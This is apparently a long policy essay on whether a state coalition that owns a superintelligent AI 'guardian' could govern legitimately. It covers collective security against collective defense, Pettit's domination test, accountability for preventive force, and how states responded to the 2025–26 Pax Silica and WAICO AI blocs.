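An outsider's attack on a member can be hard to judge. Suppose the guardian sabotages the chips of the tenth state in the earlier example, and that state then fires missiles at Germany. Germany is a victim under collective defense, but under collective security that depends on whether the sabotage counts as an attack. The League had a similar problem. Lawyers of the time treated war as a formal condition that states entered by declaring it, so armed reprisals and interventions didn't clearly count as war until League practice changed after 1931. A guardian would probably work mostly by sabotage, so if its mandate defined an attack as bombs and troops only, the coalition could do almost anything short of that to outsiders without breaking its own rule.

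The collective-defense mandate works worst when a member attacks an outsider. At first the guardian has no instructions. Once the outsider strikes back on the member's territory, that counts as an attack on a member, and the guardian must defend the state that started the war. NATO governments can avoid this result because they decide for themselves what help to give. In 1964, when Turkey was considering an invasion of Cyprus, President Johnson warned its prime minister that the allies might not defend Turkey if the invasion brought in the Soviet Union. The coalition could write in an exception for members that attack first, but someone would then have to decide who attacked first, which is the hardest part of collective security.

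The collective-security mandate calls for the right response in this case, but the guardian would have to enforce it against one of its owners. If any single government could use the kill switches in Forethought's plan, a founder that the others had named as an aggressor could turn the guardian off. It would be hard to keep the switches as protection against an American takeover without also giving each founder a way to escape enforcement.

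India and Pakistan are outside the nine founders, and both have nuclear weapons. A collective defense mandate would let them fight a nuclear war, even though preventing such wars is one of the main reasons to build a guardian. Members might claim that fallout amounts to an attack on them, although neither country would be attacking them. Under a collective security mandate, members would have to choose a side unless they told the guardian to disable both sides' weapons. That might be the best rule for a nuclear exchange, but in a land war it would reward a quick invader, who would keep whatever it had seized before the weapons stopped working. Restoring the old border would require a judgment about which border was lawful.

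The last case, the member with a secret AI project, is important because members have most of the chips and many of the best researchers. Under collective defense, the guardian may treat an outsider's training run as preparation for an attack, but it may not act against the same run by a member. Under collective security it may act against both, but only because the accused state has no vote. Under Forethought's voting rule, the United States could block any two-thirds vote against itself. The Security Council's permanent members can also veto military action against themselves, and they probably would not have accepted the Charter otherwise. The leading member of a guardian coalition would probably demand the same power.

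### Cyprus, 1974

NATO has had to deal with a conflict between two of its members. Cyprus, which was not a NATO member, became independent in 1960, and Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a treaty guaranteeing its constitution. On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup against the Cypriot president by officers who favoured union with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later, citing the 1960 treaty, which allowed one guarantor to act alone to restore the constitutional order if the three couldn't act together. The Greek government and the regime it had helped to install in Cyprus both collapsed within days. In mid-August Turkey attacked again and took control of more than a third of the island.

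NATO did not invoke Article 5. Cyprus was not a member, so neither the coup nor the invasion was an attack on one, although Greek soldiers stationed on the island fought Turkish ones. The alliance left the matter to diplomacy and pressure from individual governments. Britain held talks with Greece and Turkey in Geneva, but they failed. Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's military command and did not return until 1980. The US Congress stopped arms sales to Turkey in 1975, and Turkey responded by suspending operations at American bases. The Security Council demanded a ceasefire and an end to foreign military intervention, but enforced neither.

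NATO may have helped keep Greece and Turkey from fighting a full war, since both had reasons to preserve their ties to the United States. It is hard to say how much it helped, because the Greek government fell at the critical moment and Greece's armed forces were in poor shape to fight.

A guardian with the collective-defense mandate would have stayed out of the 1974 conflict between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, as NATO did. Because it would have belonged to both countries, each would have had reason to ask it about the other's troops and to worry about what the other learned from it. With the collective-security mandate, the members would have had to decide who the aggressor was, and the answer might have changed within a month. Greece had helped to overthrow the government of Cyprus. Turkey had some legal basis for its landing in July but much less for its offensive in August, when the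 coup had already failed. A guardian that acted immediately in July might have defended a regime installed by the coup.

### What an AI enforcer would change

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist (realists think states must rely on their own power because no higher authority can protect them), made the best-known case against collective security in the mid-1990s. His central objection is that it depends on trust, since a state that relies on the group must be sure that the others will come to its aid and won't become aggressors themselves. Yet the system exists because some states do become aggressors, and its supporters haven't explained how the rest can stop fearing each other. If the group fails to act, a state that neglected its own defences is in serious danger.

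He also lists nine practical difficulties, and a guardian would remove or reduce several of them. States try to shift the burden of fighting onto others, but a guardian has no soldiers to lose. Coalitions take a long time to assemble (the one that liberated Kuwait in 1991 needed more than six months), whereas a guardian could act within hours. People who hate war enough to renounce it may be unwilling to fight for a distant victim, but this would matter less if the guardian could disable an army without killing anyone. The guardian might also stop a local war without spreading it, though coalition members would still have to fear retaliation. Old hatreds can prevent former enemies from policing a region together, and a guardian would not have those hatreds, although its owners might.

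The other difficulties arise before anyone has to fight. States may disagree about who the aggressor is. They may think an act of aggression was justified, as many people think Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia was, since it ended Pol Pot's rule in 1979, or they may refuse to condemn a friend. They also don't want to give up the right to decide whether to go to war. A guardian makes this last difficulty worse, because a government that has second thoughts can keep its army at home but may be unable to hold back a machine it only partly controls.

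A guardian with better surveillance could settle some disputes about aggression by showing who fired first, if others believed its evidence. But who fired first is often only part of the question. Israel struck first in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and a perfect record of every shot would not show whether the strike was aggression or self-defence. American Foreign Relations' *Dilemmas of collective security* describes how a UN committee worked for 24 years before agreeing on a tortuous definition of aggression in 1974. Opponents had warned that any definition would be "a signpost for the guilty and a trap for the innocent". This is a serious worry for an AI that follows its instructions literally, since a government could plan its attack to stay just outside the definition.

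Most governments' reluctance to fight has also been a safeguard. When the League or the UN wrongly blamed a state, or blamed the right state for bad reasons, usually not much happened. A guardian would carry out mistaken decisions as efficiently as correct ones. So Mearsheimer's objections that still apply matter more than they did when he made them.

Charles and Clifford Kupchan replied to Mearsheimer in 1995. They thought he had attacked an ideal version of collective security that requires automatic action and a great deal of trust. They defended looser forms, including a concert, in which a few great powers consult regularly and coordinate their response to a threat. Europe had such a concert after 1815, and its great powers didn't fight each other until 1854. The Kupchans argued that even an imperfect system deters aggressors better than separate states looking after themselves, because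 an aggressor must plan for a larger coalition. They also argued that little is lost by trying, because if some members fail to act, the threatened states can still band together as they would have done anyway. Mearsheimer answered that a concert is just the balance of power with regular meetings, and that the European one worked well only until about 1823.

A guardian would strengthen the first part of the Kupchans' argument, since it could bring overwhelming force against almost any aggressor. It would badly weaken the second part, because states that had accepted a ban on building their own superintelligence could not easily defend themselves if the guardian failed to protect them or turned against them. The Kupchans also argued that collective security requires that no state be too strong for the others to restrain. A leading member with half of the guardian's data centres on its territory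 might well be too strong.

### A defensive coalition against superintelligence

*The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares its proposed US–China halt to a defensive military coalition, which it defines as one formed to defeat an urgent external threat. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI contrasts such coalitions with NATO, which exists to deter attacks. It expects deterrence to fail against superintelligence because some powerful people would see superintelligence as a prize worth any risk. The coalition must therefore make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

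The historical cases are good evidence that bitter rivals can work together, even at great expense. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output. The cases are weaker evidence that rivals would cooperate against superintelligence, because in most of MIRI's examples an enemy army was already advancing and nobody in the coalition hoped to profit from its victory. MIRI acknowledges the objection that superintelligence may not be a clear, external or beatable threat. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and that one can imagine a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a hostile foreign power.

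The first half of this reply is plausible, but the second doesn't solve the problem. Such a data centre would have to be on some state's territory, and today the most likely locations are the United States and China, which would lead the coalition. A mandate that allowed action only against outsiders would not cover the most likely offenders.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow any member to use sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort against a state trying to build superintelligence, "whether a Party or a non-Party". Because it covers members as well as outsiders, the agreement is closer in this respect to collective security than to a defensive coalition. Its legal basis, however, comes from collective defense. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 and argues that the speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But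 Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. Many governments reject even the much narrower claim that a state may strike first when an ordinary attack is imminent.

The draft also leaves the decision to strike with individual members, much as the League did with sanctions. A member needs "credible evidence", and the Executive Council reviews its action only afterwards. The Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against its own strike or an inspection on its own territory. No other member has this protection. Smaller states would get something like collective security, with these two states as judges. The two judges would rely on mutual surveillance and the threat of force against each other, which is not very different from deterrence. Since governments would do the enforcing themselves, Mearsheimer's doubts about their willingness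 to fight would also apply in full, especially if the offender had nuclear weapons.

MIRI notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat that created them. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists each kept their own army and resumed their civil war after Japan surrendered. A coalition that jointly owned a guardian could not divide it as easily, and no surrender would mark the end of the coalition's job, because someone could always try to build another superintelligence.

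## Whether rule over states without a vote is hegemony

Under either of those mandates, most of the world would have to obey rules it had no part in writing. A guardian might prevent every catastrophe on its list and still wrong the people who live under it. Their reaction would not show whether it had wronged them, since people often put up with unjust rule and sometimes resist fair rule.

### Leadership, hegemony and empire

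Hegemony is an arrangement in which one state or bloc sets the rules that others live under. The word comes from a Greek verb meaning "to lead", but leadership is weaker than hegemony because followers choose to follow and can stop. In an empire, which is stronger than hegemony, the ruling state gives orders that weaker states must obey, often about how they govern themselves.

By this definition, a coalition that banned large training runs everywhere would be a hegemon. It would become an empire if it also used the guardian to run other countries' internal affairs. A hegemon doesn't necessarily do anything wrong, since some provide things that everyone wants. The political scientist Duncan Snidal distinguished benevolent leaders, which supply public goods to all, from coercive ones, which force others to contribute.

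Lanoszka (2011) argues in a conference draft, *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, that this line is hard to draw. A weak state that agrees with a far stronger one may have had no real alternative, and a state that pays under pressure may still gain from what it pays for. He suggests asking whether states chose their leader, or whether a dominant state supervises their decisions and determines their status. The coalition in Forethought's plan would supervise other states, since it would monitor their training runs and vote on their standing.

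### Pettit's test of domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more exact test in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016). Under this test, one party dominates another in some choice if it can intentionally interfere with that choice without the other's permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and deceiving the person who has to choose. Having the power to interfere is enough, even if the stronger party never uses it. As a rough measure, Pettit uses an "eyeball test": free people can look others in the eye without reason to fear or defer to them.

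Pettit gives the example of a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects from one another. They may have nothing to fear from their neighbours, but the government could start mistreating them whenever it liked, and they could not stop it. A guardian would put excluded states in much the same position. It might protect them from invasion, engineered pandemics and each other's AI projects, but they would have no control over the guardian.

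Some of its owners would not have much control either. The other eight founders would also depend on American goodwill for everything except major decisions.

### The argument from having no say

The case against the guardian's rule over excluded states can take this form:

1. Anyone who lives under an institution's force has a right to a say in how it uses that force.
2. The guardian would use or threaten force against excluded states.
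3. Excluded states would have no say in how it did so.
4. So the guardian's rule over them would be illegitimate.

"Illegitimate" here means the coalition would have no right to rule, whatever people believed about it. Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. Most people think a government can make unjust laws and still have the right to govern.

Using force on someone doesn't always require giving them a say. A burglar has no right to vote on whether the householder may stop him, and the coalition could argue that the guardian would only stop states from endangering everyone else. But the coalition would also write the rules and search every state for violations, and a householder doesn't do that to his neighbours. The coalition would also have trained a superintelligence itself, which it forbids other states to do. If training one imposes a wrongful risk on the whole world, the coalition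 imposed that risk first, without asking. If training one is acceptable when the developer is careful enough, an excluded state could say that it is being careful, and the coalition would be a poor judge of that.

Tourists are another apparent exception, since they must obey laws they can't vote on, but they chose to come and can go home. Nobody could leave the guardian's territory. A narrower principle is consistent with both examples: people who can't escape a standing power that makes, interprets and enforces rules have a right to a say in it. The coalition's smaller members could hardly reject this principle, since it is one of their best reasons for demanding votes.

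Under Forethought's draft treaty, the stated penalty for losing good standing is the loss of benefits and AI trade. Refusing to trade isn't normally a use of force, but it comes much closer when the seller has a monopoly on a technology that everyone needs and forbids anyone else to make it. A guardian in the sense used here must also be able to do more than recommend embargoes. If it could sabotage data centres, it would threaten force even if every state obeyed.

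Excluded states could still argue, lobby and bargain. Forethought also reserves 10 per cent of the project's equity for countries in good standing. Even if those shares carried votes, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would have only about 0.9 per cent of the total, just short of the 1 per cent investment that earns a seat on the board.

The argument mostly holds if its first premise is narrowed. The coalition would lack the usual basis for a right to rule and would have to show that another basis could replace it.

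### Four harder cases

A guardian that never interfered with anyone and was as easy to overlook as Yudkowsky's Sysop would still dominate excluded states by Pettit's test, because its restraint would depend on its owners. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a power that nobody will use takes away little freedom. This reply is reasonable if nobody can change the guardian's limits, but less convincing if the owners can amend its mandate, since an excluded state would then have to predict the politics of nine countries for decades.

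If payments from AI profits doubled a poor outside country's income, its government could reasonably prefer the money to a vote. But the coalition's members would decide which countries were in good standing, so they could threaten to withdraw every payment. A country that came to depend on the money would have more reason to defer to the coalition than before, so generosity could worsen the domination even if it made the arrangement worth accepting.

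Letting any state join the coalition would do much less to justify the guardian's rules if they also bound states that declined to join. New members of the European Union accept thousands of rules that they didn't write, and few people consider this domination, but a country that stays out of the EU still lives mainly under its own laws.

Forethought's terms would also be demanding. Members with two-thirds of the votes could keep out a country that was willing to invest and follow the rules. If the project raised only the trillion dollars that Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by 2030, a 1 per cent share would cost $10 billion, close to the annual output of Malawi. Joining would also bring little power, because the nine founders would keep 67 per cent of the equity, just over two-thirds. If they agreed, they could pass any major decision even if every later member voted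 against it.

The case for the coalition is strongest if the guardian's mandate is limited to threats of human extinction. Pettit doesn't count the freedom to interfere arbitrarily with others among the basic liberties, because not everyone could have it at once. A state that risks everyone's lives is claiming that kind of freedom, so stopping it takes away nothing it had a right to. But somebody has to decide which projects threaten extinction, and experts disagree widely about that. Even under a narrow mandate, the guardian would also be able to do much more than it is permitted to do. Its rule would be easiest to defend if the ban on such projects also covered the members' own new projects, and if someone other than the members decided who had broken it.

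### Emergency, dictatorships and feasibility

Defenders of the coalition could argue that if a rival superintelligence might kill everyone next year, nobody has time to design a fair world assembly. Such an emergency would probably justify stopping a particular training run, but it is a weaker justification for permanent rule. The Roman Republic gave dictators enormous power in a crisis, but for six months at most. Forethought accepts part of this point, since it recommends explicitly interim arrangements and credible reassurances about other countries' sovereignty. However, a guardian is hard to make temporary because the danger it guards against doesn't end.

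Another defence is that a universal body would give votes to dictatorships. A dictator's delegate adds little to the people's control over the guardian and might vote to make its mandate worse. Pettit himself thinks that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against domination by other states. But Gädeke (2016) argues in *The Domination of States* that anyone who dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, because they lose the power to establish a political order of their own. If the people of an excluded dictatorship overthrew their ruler, the guardian's mandate would still bind them and they would still have no vote. Gädeke also denies that greater freedom for individuals could justify dominating their state.

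Even if Pettit is right, his view doesn't support the list of nine founders. It might justify leaving out Russia, but not France, India, Brazil or South Africa, which are democracies.

Forethought admits that its founding group is unjust but defends it as feasible. An adviser or a Canadian minister could fairly make this argument, but it would sound worse from the United States, whose expected refusal is the main reason a wider group isn't feasible. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar point with the example of a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he won't return this child without a ransom, and that the parents should therefore pay. Perhaps they should, but the kidnapper can't decently offer this as a justification. Still, an excluded state has to choose among the options that exist, and it might reasonably prefer rule by nine governments to rule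 by one.

### Accountability for preventive force

If excluded states can't have a vote, the coalition could at least be accountable to someone for what the guardian does. The most developed proposal for such accountability came soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) argues that military action against harms that are neither occurring nor imminent can be justified, but only under rules that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attack.

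A government that wanted to intervene would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a review by an impartial body afterwards. The reviewers would check whether both sides had told the truth and whether the force had been proportionate. If they found against the intervening government, it would face sanctions and, if it was occupying territory, lose much of its control there. It might have to deposit compensation in advance, as in the settlement of the US–Iran hostage crisis in 1981, so that it couldn't refuse to pay. The Council could treat votes on the review as procedural, which would prevent the intervening government from vetoing them.

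States that had opposed the action would also be held accountable for their position. If the threat proved real, they might have to help pay for reconstruction or keep the peace, according to the account of the scheme in *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018). If the Council blocked it, the action's supporters could take their case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own procedures for evidence and review.

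Among many objections to the proposal, *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) questions how a state can be liable to attack before it has attacked anyone. Banta reports Buchanan's later answer that preventive force can be a kind of self-defence against those wrongfully imposing a dire risk. This answer suits a secret superintelligence project better than most cases, because the project could kill people by accident even if its owners had no aggressive plans.

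Other critics worried about the resulting world order. David Luban thought that a general rule allowing preventive war would license too many wars. Richard Tuck doubted that the reviewers could restrain powerful states without near-sovereign power. Peter Sutch objected that a fallback to democracies would give some states special rights to govern others. Buchanan replied that these objections are reasons for caution but not conclusive, and that powerful states would accept review because they need credibility and allies. Banta objects that the rules do too little about the harm that follows a war, especially one that replaces a government. This objection would matter less for a guardian that could disable a data centre without an invasion. But Tuck's objection would be stronger, because a coalition with a superintelligence might not need allies and so might have less reason to accept review.

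Applied to a guardian, the rules would require roughly the following.

| Rule in the 2004 proposal | What it would require of a guardian |
|---|---|
| A contract with diverse states | Excluded states, including rivals, help to write the conditions for intervention |
| Evidence before action | Outsiders examine the evidence first, or within days if waiting is too dangerous |
| Impartial review afterwards | The guardian preserves the target's files and chips, and gives reviewers its own records |
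| Penalties for unjustified action | The coalition deposits something it still needs, such as chips, with a third party |
| Penalties for unjustified opposition | States that blocked a necessary intervention bear part of the cost |

Review would be especially important because even an accurate guardian could make many mistakes. Suppose it checks 1,000 large data centres, two of which hide a forbidden training run, and has a 99 per cent chance of judging each one correctly. It will probably find both, but it will also wrongly flag about ten others. If it acted against every centre it flagged, roughly five in six interventions would be mistakes. A real guardian would presumably investigate further before acting, but excluded states would want someone else to confirm that it had done so.

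The reviewers' job would be harder than it would have been in Iraq, where inspectors could search for weapons and find none. If the guardian stopped a training run, the reviewers would have to judge what the unfinished model would have become. They might need their own AI to do this, and their independence would be doubtful if the coalition supplied it.

Penalties for opposition are also poorly suited to this arrangement. They make sense for a state that could have blocked an intervention, but an excluded state would have no vote to misuse. Within the coalition, they would discourage a government such as Germany's from voting against an intervention, even though its doubts might be the best protection excluded states had.

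### A concert of democracies

The coalition could not serve as the democratic fallback in Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, because it would be judging its own case. A wider group of democracies might be able to. Several American writers proposed such a group in the 2000s, called a concert or league of democracies. *Why a League of Democracies Will Not Work* (2009) recounts that the idea was supported by John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate, and by prominent Democratic advisers, who imagined about fifty members.

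Supporters of a league of democracies wanted a body that could act when the Security Council was deadlocked. NATO had already done this over Kosovo in 1999, and a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2008) argued that a league would have even greater legitimacy because it would include democracies such as India and Brazil. Brookings' *Preventive war a useful tool* added that a government should reconsider if it can't persuade other democracies, as should have happened over Iraq. This is probably the best argument for using the league as a fallback, since it would make the league a check on its strongest member.

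But the members might have struggled to agree. Carothers (2008) thought the plan rested on the false assumptions that democracies work well together and that anyone besides the United States wanted it. A defence of the concert published by the Carnegie Council replied that one could make the same complaint about any large international institution. That is fair, but critics could also point to particular disagreements. According to The American Interest's *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007), India and other formerly colonised democracies defend sovereignty in almost the same absolute terms as autocracies do. The article also noted that the UN gets its legitimacy from its universal membership, even though that membership often paralyses it.

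In one version of the concert, members would have promised never to use force against each other. They could then have authorised force against outsiders while exempting themselves, much as the collective-defense guardian would. China was understandably hostile to the idea. The guardian's coalition would have all these problems in a worse form, because it would have nine founders instead of fifty members and would leave out India, Brazil and South Africa, whose inclusion was one of the concert's main selling points.

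Buchanan and Keohane later suggested a way to avoid ruling over anyone without consent. In their precommitment regime, a democratic government would authorize certain other states in advance to intervene on its territory if it were violently overthrown, and it could withdraw that authorization at any time. A reply in Ethics & International Affairs (2011) pointed out that nearly all the major humanitarian crises since the Cold War had occurred in states that weren't democracies, which the scheme wouldn't cover. A guardian that acted only with such consent would pass Pettit's test, because each state would control the guardian's power over it. But a government planning a secret training run would never sign, or would withdraw before the run began.

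## How excluded states resist without attacking

Few excluded states would sign the kind of advance consent that Buchanan and Keohane proposed, but a government that refuses might still decide to live with the guardian rather than resist it. Political scientists have argued for decades about what states do when one state or bloc becomes far more powerful than the rest, and their theories predict different responses to a guardian. The rival AI groupings that the United States and China set up in 2025 and 2026 offer a first, weak test of those predictions.

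### Five theories and three kinds of state

Kenneth Waltz, a realist like Mearsheimer, made the classic argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states balance against power, by arming themselves or joining the weaker side, because they can't count on the strongest state staying friendly. By this reasoning, an excluded state would resist even a guardian with an admirable mandate, because the coalition's intentions could change. But no alliance formed against the United States after the Cold War, which counted against the theory. Waltz replied that a balance would return but that his theory couldn't predict when. That reply is not much help with a guardian, because a balance that starts to form after the coalition has a decisive strategic advantage would come too late.

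Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally against the state that most threatens them, rather than the most powerful one. How threatening a state looks depends on its total strength, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States against the weaker but closer Soviet Union. A guardian's owners would have enormous strength and ability to attack, and distance would offer no protection from a machine that works through computer networks. Of the four factors, the coalition could easily improve only how aggressive it seems.

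In 1999 William Wohlforth gave a different explanation for the missing alliance against the United States. He thought that states stop balancing when the lead is too large, because catching up is too expensive and a state that tries will alarm its own neighbours first. On this view most excluded states would give in once the guardian was running, but they could see the lead growing beforehand, which would give them a reason to resist early. Accepting American dominance was also fairly safe in 1999, since Russia and China kept nuclear weapons that made an American invasion unthinkable. Accepting a guardian that could disable those weapons would be much more dangerous.

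Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, writing separately in 2005, described a milder response called soft balancing. States that can't match the leader's forces can still delay it, refuse it the use of their territory and oppose it in international bodies. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil, but the invasion went ahead. Critics pointed out that soft balancing looks just like ordinary disagreement, since the French government may simply have thought the war was a bad idea. A fair test is whether a state would have acted the same way if the leader had been much weaker.

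A state could also bandwagon instead of balancing, which means joining the stronger side for protection or, as Randall Schweller stressed in 1994, for a share of the gains. Or it could hedge by keeping ties with both sides so that neither can dictate to it.

| Theory | Nuclear rival, such as China | Middle power, such as Indonesia | Poor state, such as Togo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing against power | Races to build its own superintelligence and recruits allies | Joins the rival | Joins the rival but adds little |
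| Balancing against threat | Resists unless it trusts the coalition's intentions | Opposes whichever bloc it fears more | Often gives in, since it can't affect the outcome |
| Acquiescence | Resists early, then stops when the lead is too large | Complies | Complies |
| Soft balancing | Withholds minerals and organises opposition | Refuses inspections and sites for data centres | Votes against the coalition at the UN |
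| Bandwagoning or hedging | Joins only for a large share of control | Joins both sides if it can | Joins whichever side pays, or both |

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States launched its grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of the chips, critical minerals and other goods that AI depends on. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of it, told the Hudson Institute that the United States must also "ensure American-led systems are the global default". India and Brazil were not in the initial group, as NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* noted. By June 2026 Pax Silica included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean supports the initiative but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on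 the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada is one of the nine founders on Forethought's list, so the American government's choice of AI partners already differs from that list.

At a Pax Silica summit on 25 June, 35 economies signed a shorter text, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories favoured light regulation, private investment and joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and planned to explore exporting their AI technology together. They named no rival and didn't promise to stay out of other groups. Helberg presented the statement as an alternative to global rules for AI. According to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he also criticised "digital sovereignty", which he described as a country's attempt to build and control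 every layer of its own technology.

Three weeks later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters there. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry described WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works for the benefit of all humanity. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Sudan and Togo, signed at the end of July, the ministry reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO had 38 members by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

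Beijing presents this as a defence of equality between states. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) takes its title from a remark the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made on 5 June. In July China gave a UN meeting a paper asserting every country's right to choose its own path in technology, which Stanciuc considers the doctrine behind WAICO. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that another ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked in September about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down. He replied that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

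Taken at face value, these principles would rule out a guardian owned by nine states. They also suit China, which has a veto in the Security Council and hosts WAICO. So they are good evidence of what China would say about a coalition's guardian, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the lead itself.

### The letter telling partners to choose

Kazakhstan joined both groups. It became the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the Shanghai agreement on 16 July. The United States wanted Kazakhstan for its minerals and had celebrated its entry into Pax Silica.

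In August State Department officials had a draft letter ready for the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", the officials wrote. They said a place in Pax Silica was a commitment and could not be combined with membership in initiatives with conflicting expectations. The draft didn't mention China by name. An American official summarized the message to Reuters as "you can't have it both ways". The signatories had accepted no such condition in June. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, called the demand a futile gamble.

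Reuters couldn't find out when the department meant to send the letter, or whether officials might still change it. On 7 September, *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), by Azattyq Asia from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Central Asian service, still described Kazakhstan as the only member of both groups and said it was reportedly under pressure to decide. By early December 2026, no public report had confirmed that the letter had been sent or that Kazakhstan had left either group.

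In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, whose signatories want to use "super intelligence" to speed up research and pledged to give scientists more access to AI tools, data and computing. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists Kazakhstan and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, among the endorsers. The United States was thus still willing to work with China's partners on science, though a declaration about research matters much less than a place in Pax Silica. Even though it wasn't sent, the leaked draft may have warned other governments thinking of joining both groups that they could be penalized for it.

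The United States and nine partners, including India, went further in November with the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that they agreed to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared task. The declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Fewer than half of the Pax Silica participants signed. Perhaps governments hesitate more as commitments become more definite, although others could still sign later. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

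### The middle powers' initiative

In September 2026 four American allies, Norway, Canada, France and Finland, pushed instead for global controls on AI, the Wall Street Journal reported. That month, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany and Canada were among the 21 countries. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) notes that the United States abstained.

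The initiative led to the Paris Declaration of 9 November, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. Nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it. They promised a common framework for evaluating models, publication of non-sensitive results and faster warnings about serious incidents. The developers also committed to having ways to shut their models down, even during training. But the declaration no longer included the oversight body, and on incident reporting the signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

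Fewer governments signed than had signed the September call, and they asked for less, but they obtained promises from two of the leading American developers without the American government. That was an achievement for states that could not build such models themselves, though it depended on the companies' goodwill. A state-owned project with a guardian would have no separate companies for outsiders to approach, unless the coalition let its contractors make promises.

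### Which predictions held up

China has behaved roughly as Waltz and Walt would expect of a rival, building up its own industry and gathering partners. China's premier first proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so WAICO can't have begun as a reaction to Pax Silica. It may have been a reaction to American restrictions on chip exports, which began in 2022. WAICO has no joint model and no promise of mutual defence, so it is soft balancing at most. China is balancing more seriously at home, by building up its chip factories and AI companies.

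India's behavior fits Walt's balance-of-threat theory better than Waltz's balance-of-power theory. India was outside the first American group and has long guarded its independence from both great powers, yet it signed a declaration with the United States, the stronger of the two. China is the more obvious threat to India because the two countries have a disputed border and China has close ties to Pakistan, a founder of WAICO. But India might also have signed for the investment. If a guardian made distance irrelevant, India would lose one of its main reasons to fear China more than the United States.

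Hedging best describes how middle powers and poor states are responding. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that a think-tank study of September 2026 found many middle powers "joining everything". The newspaper had an obvious reason to favor this finding, but the lists of signatories support it. Japan and the United Kingdom endorsed both the Kyoto Vision, which is about going faster, and the Paris Declaration, which is about safety. Indonesia helped to found WAICO and endorsed an American declaration less than three months later. Togo, Tanzania and Sudan joined WAICO, while Sierra Leone signed in Paris. For poor states, the offer of cheap technology probably matters more than the balance of power. In July the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was using open-source models to lower costs for developing countries, according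 to People's Daily's *China will use AI conference to push inclusive, beneficial AI* (2026).

The middle powers' initiative does badly on the test above, although it looks like soft balancing. Norway and Canada would have good reasons to want dangerous models tested even if a weak country were building them. At least part of their fear was of the technology rather than the United States.

None of this supports acquiescence, which is unsurprising, because nobody yet has the sort of lead that Wohlforth had in mind.

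### Why trade blocs are weak evidence about a guardian

Joining Pax Silica or WAICO requires very little. A government can sign both texts, attend both summits and do nothing else, so a long list of members shows mainly that joining is easy. But a guardian's coalition would ask members to give up building their own superintelligence and to share responsibility for using force.

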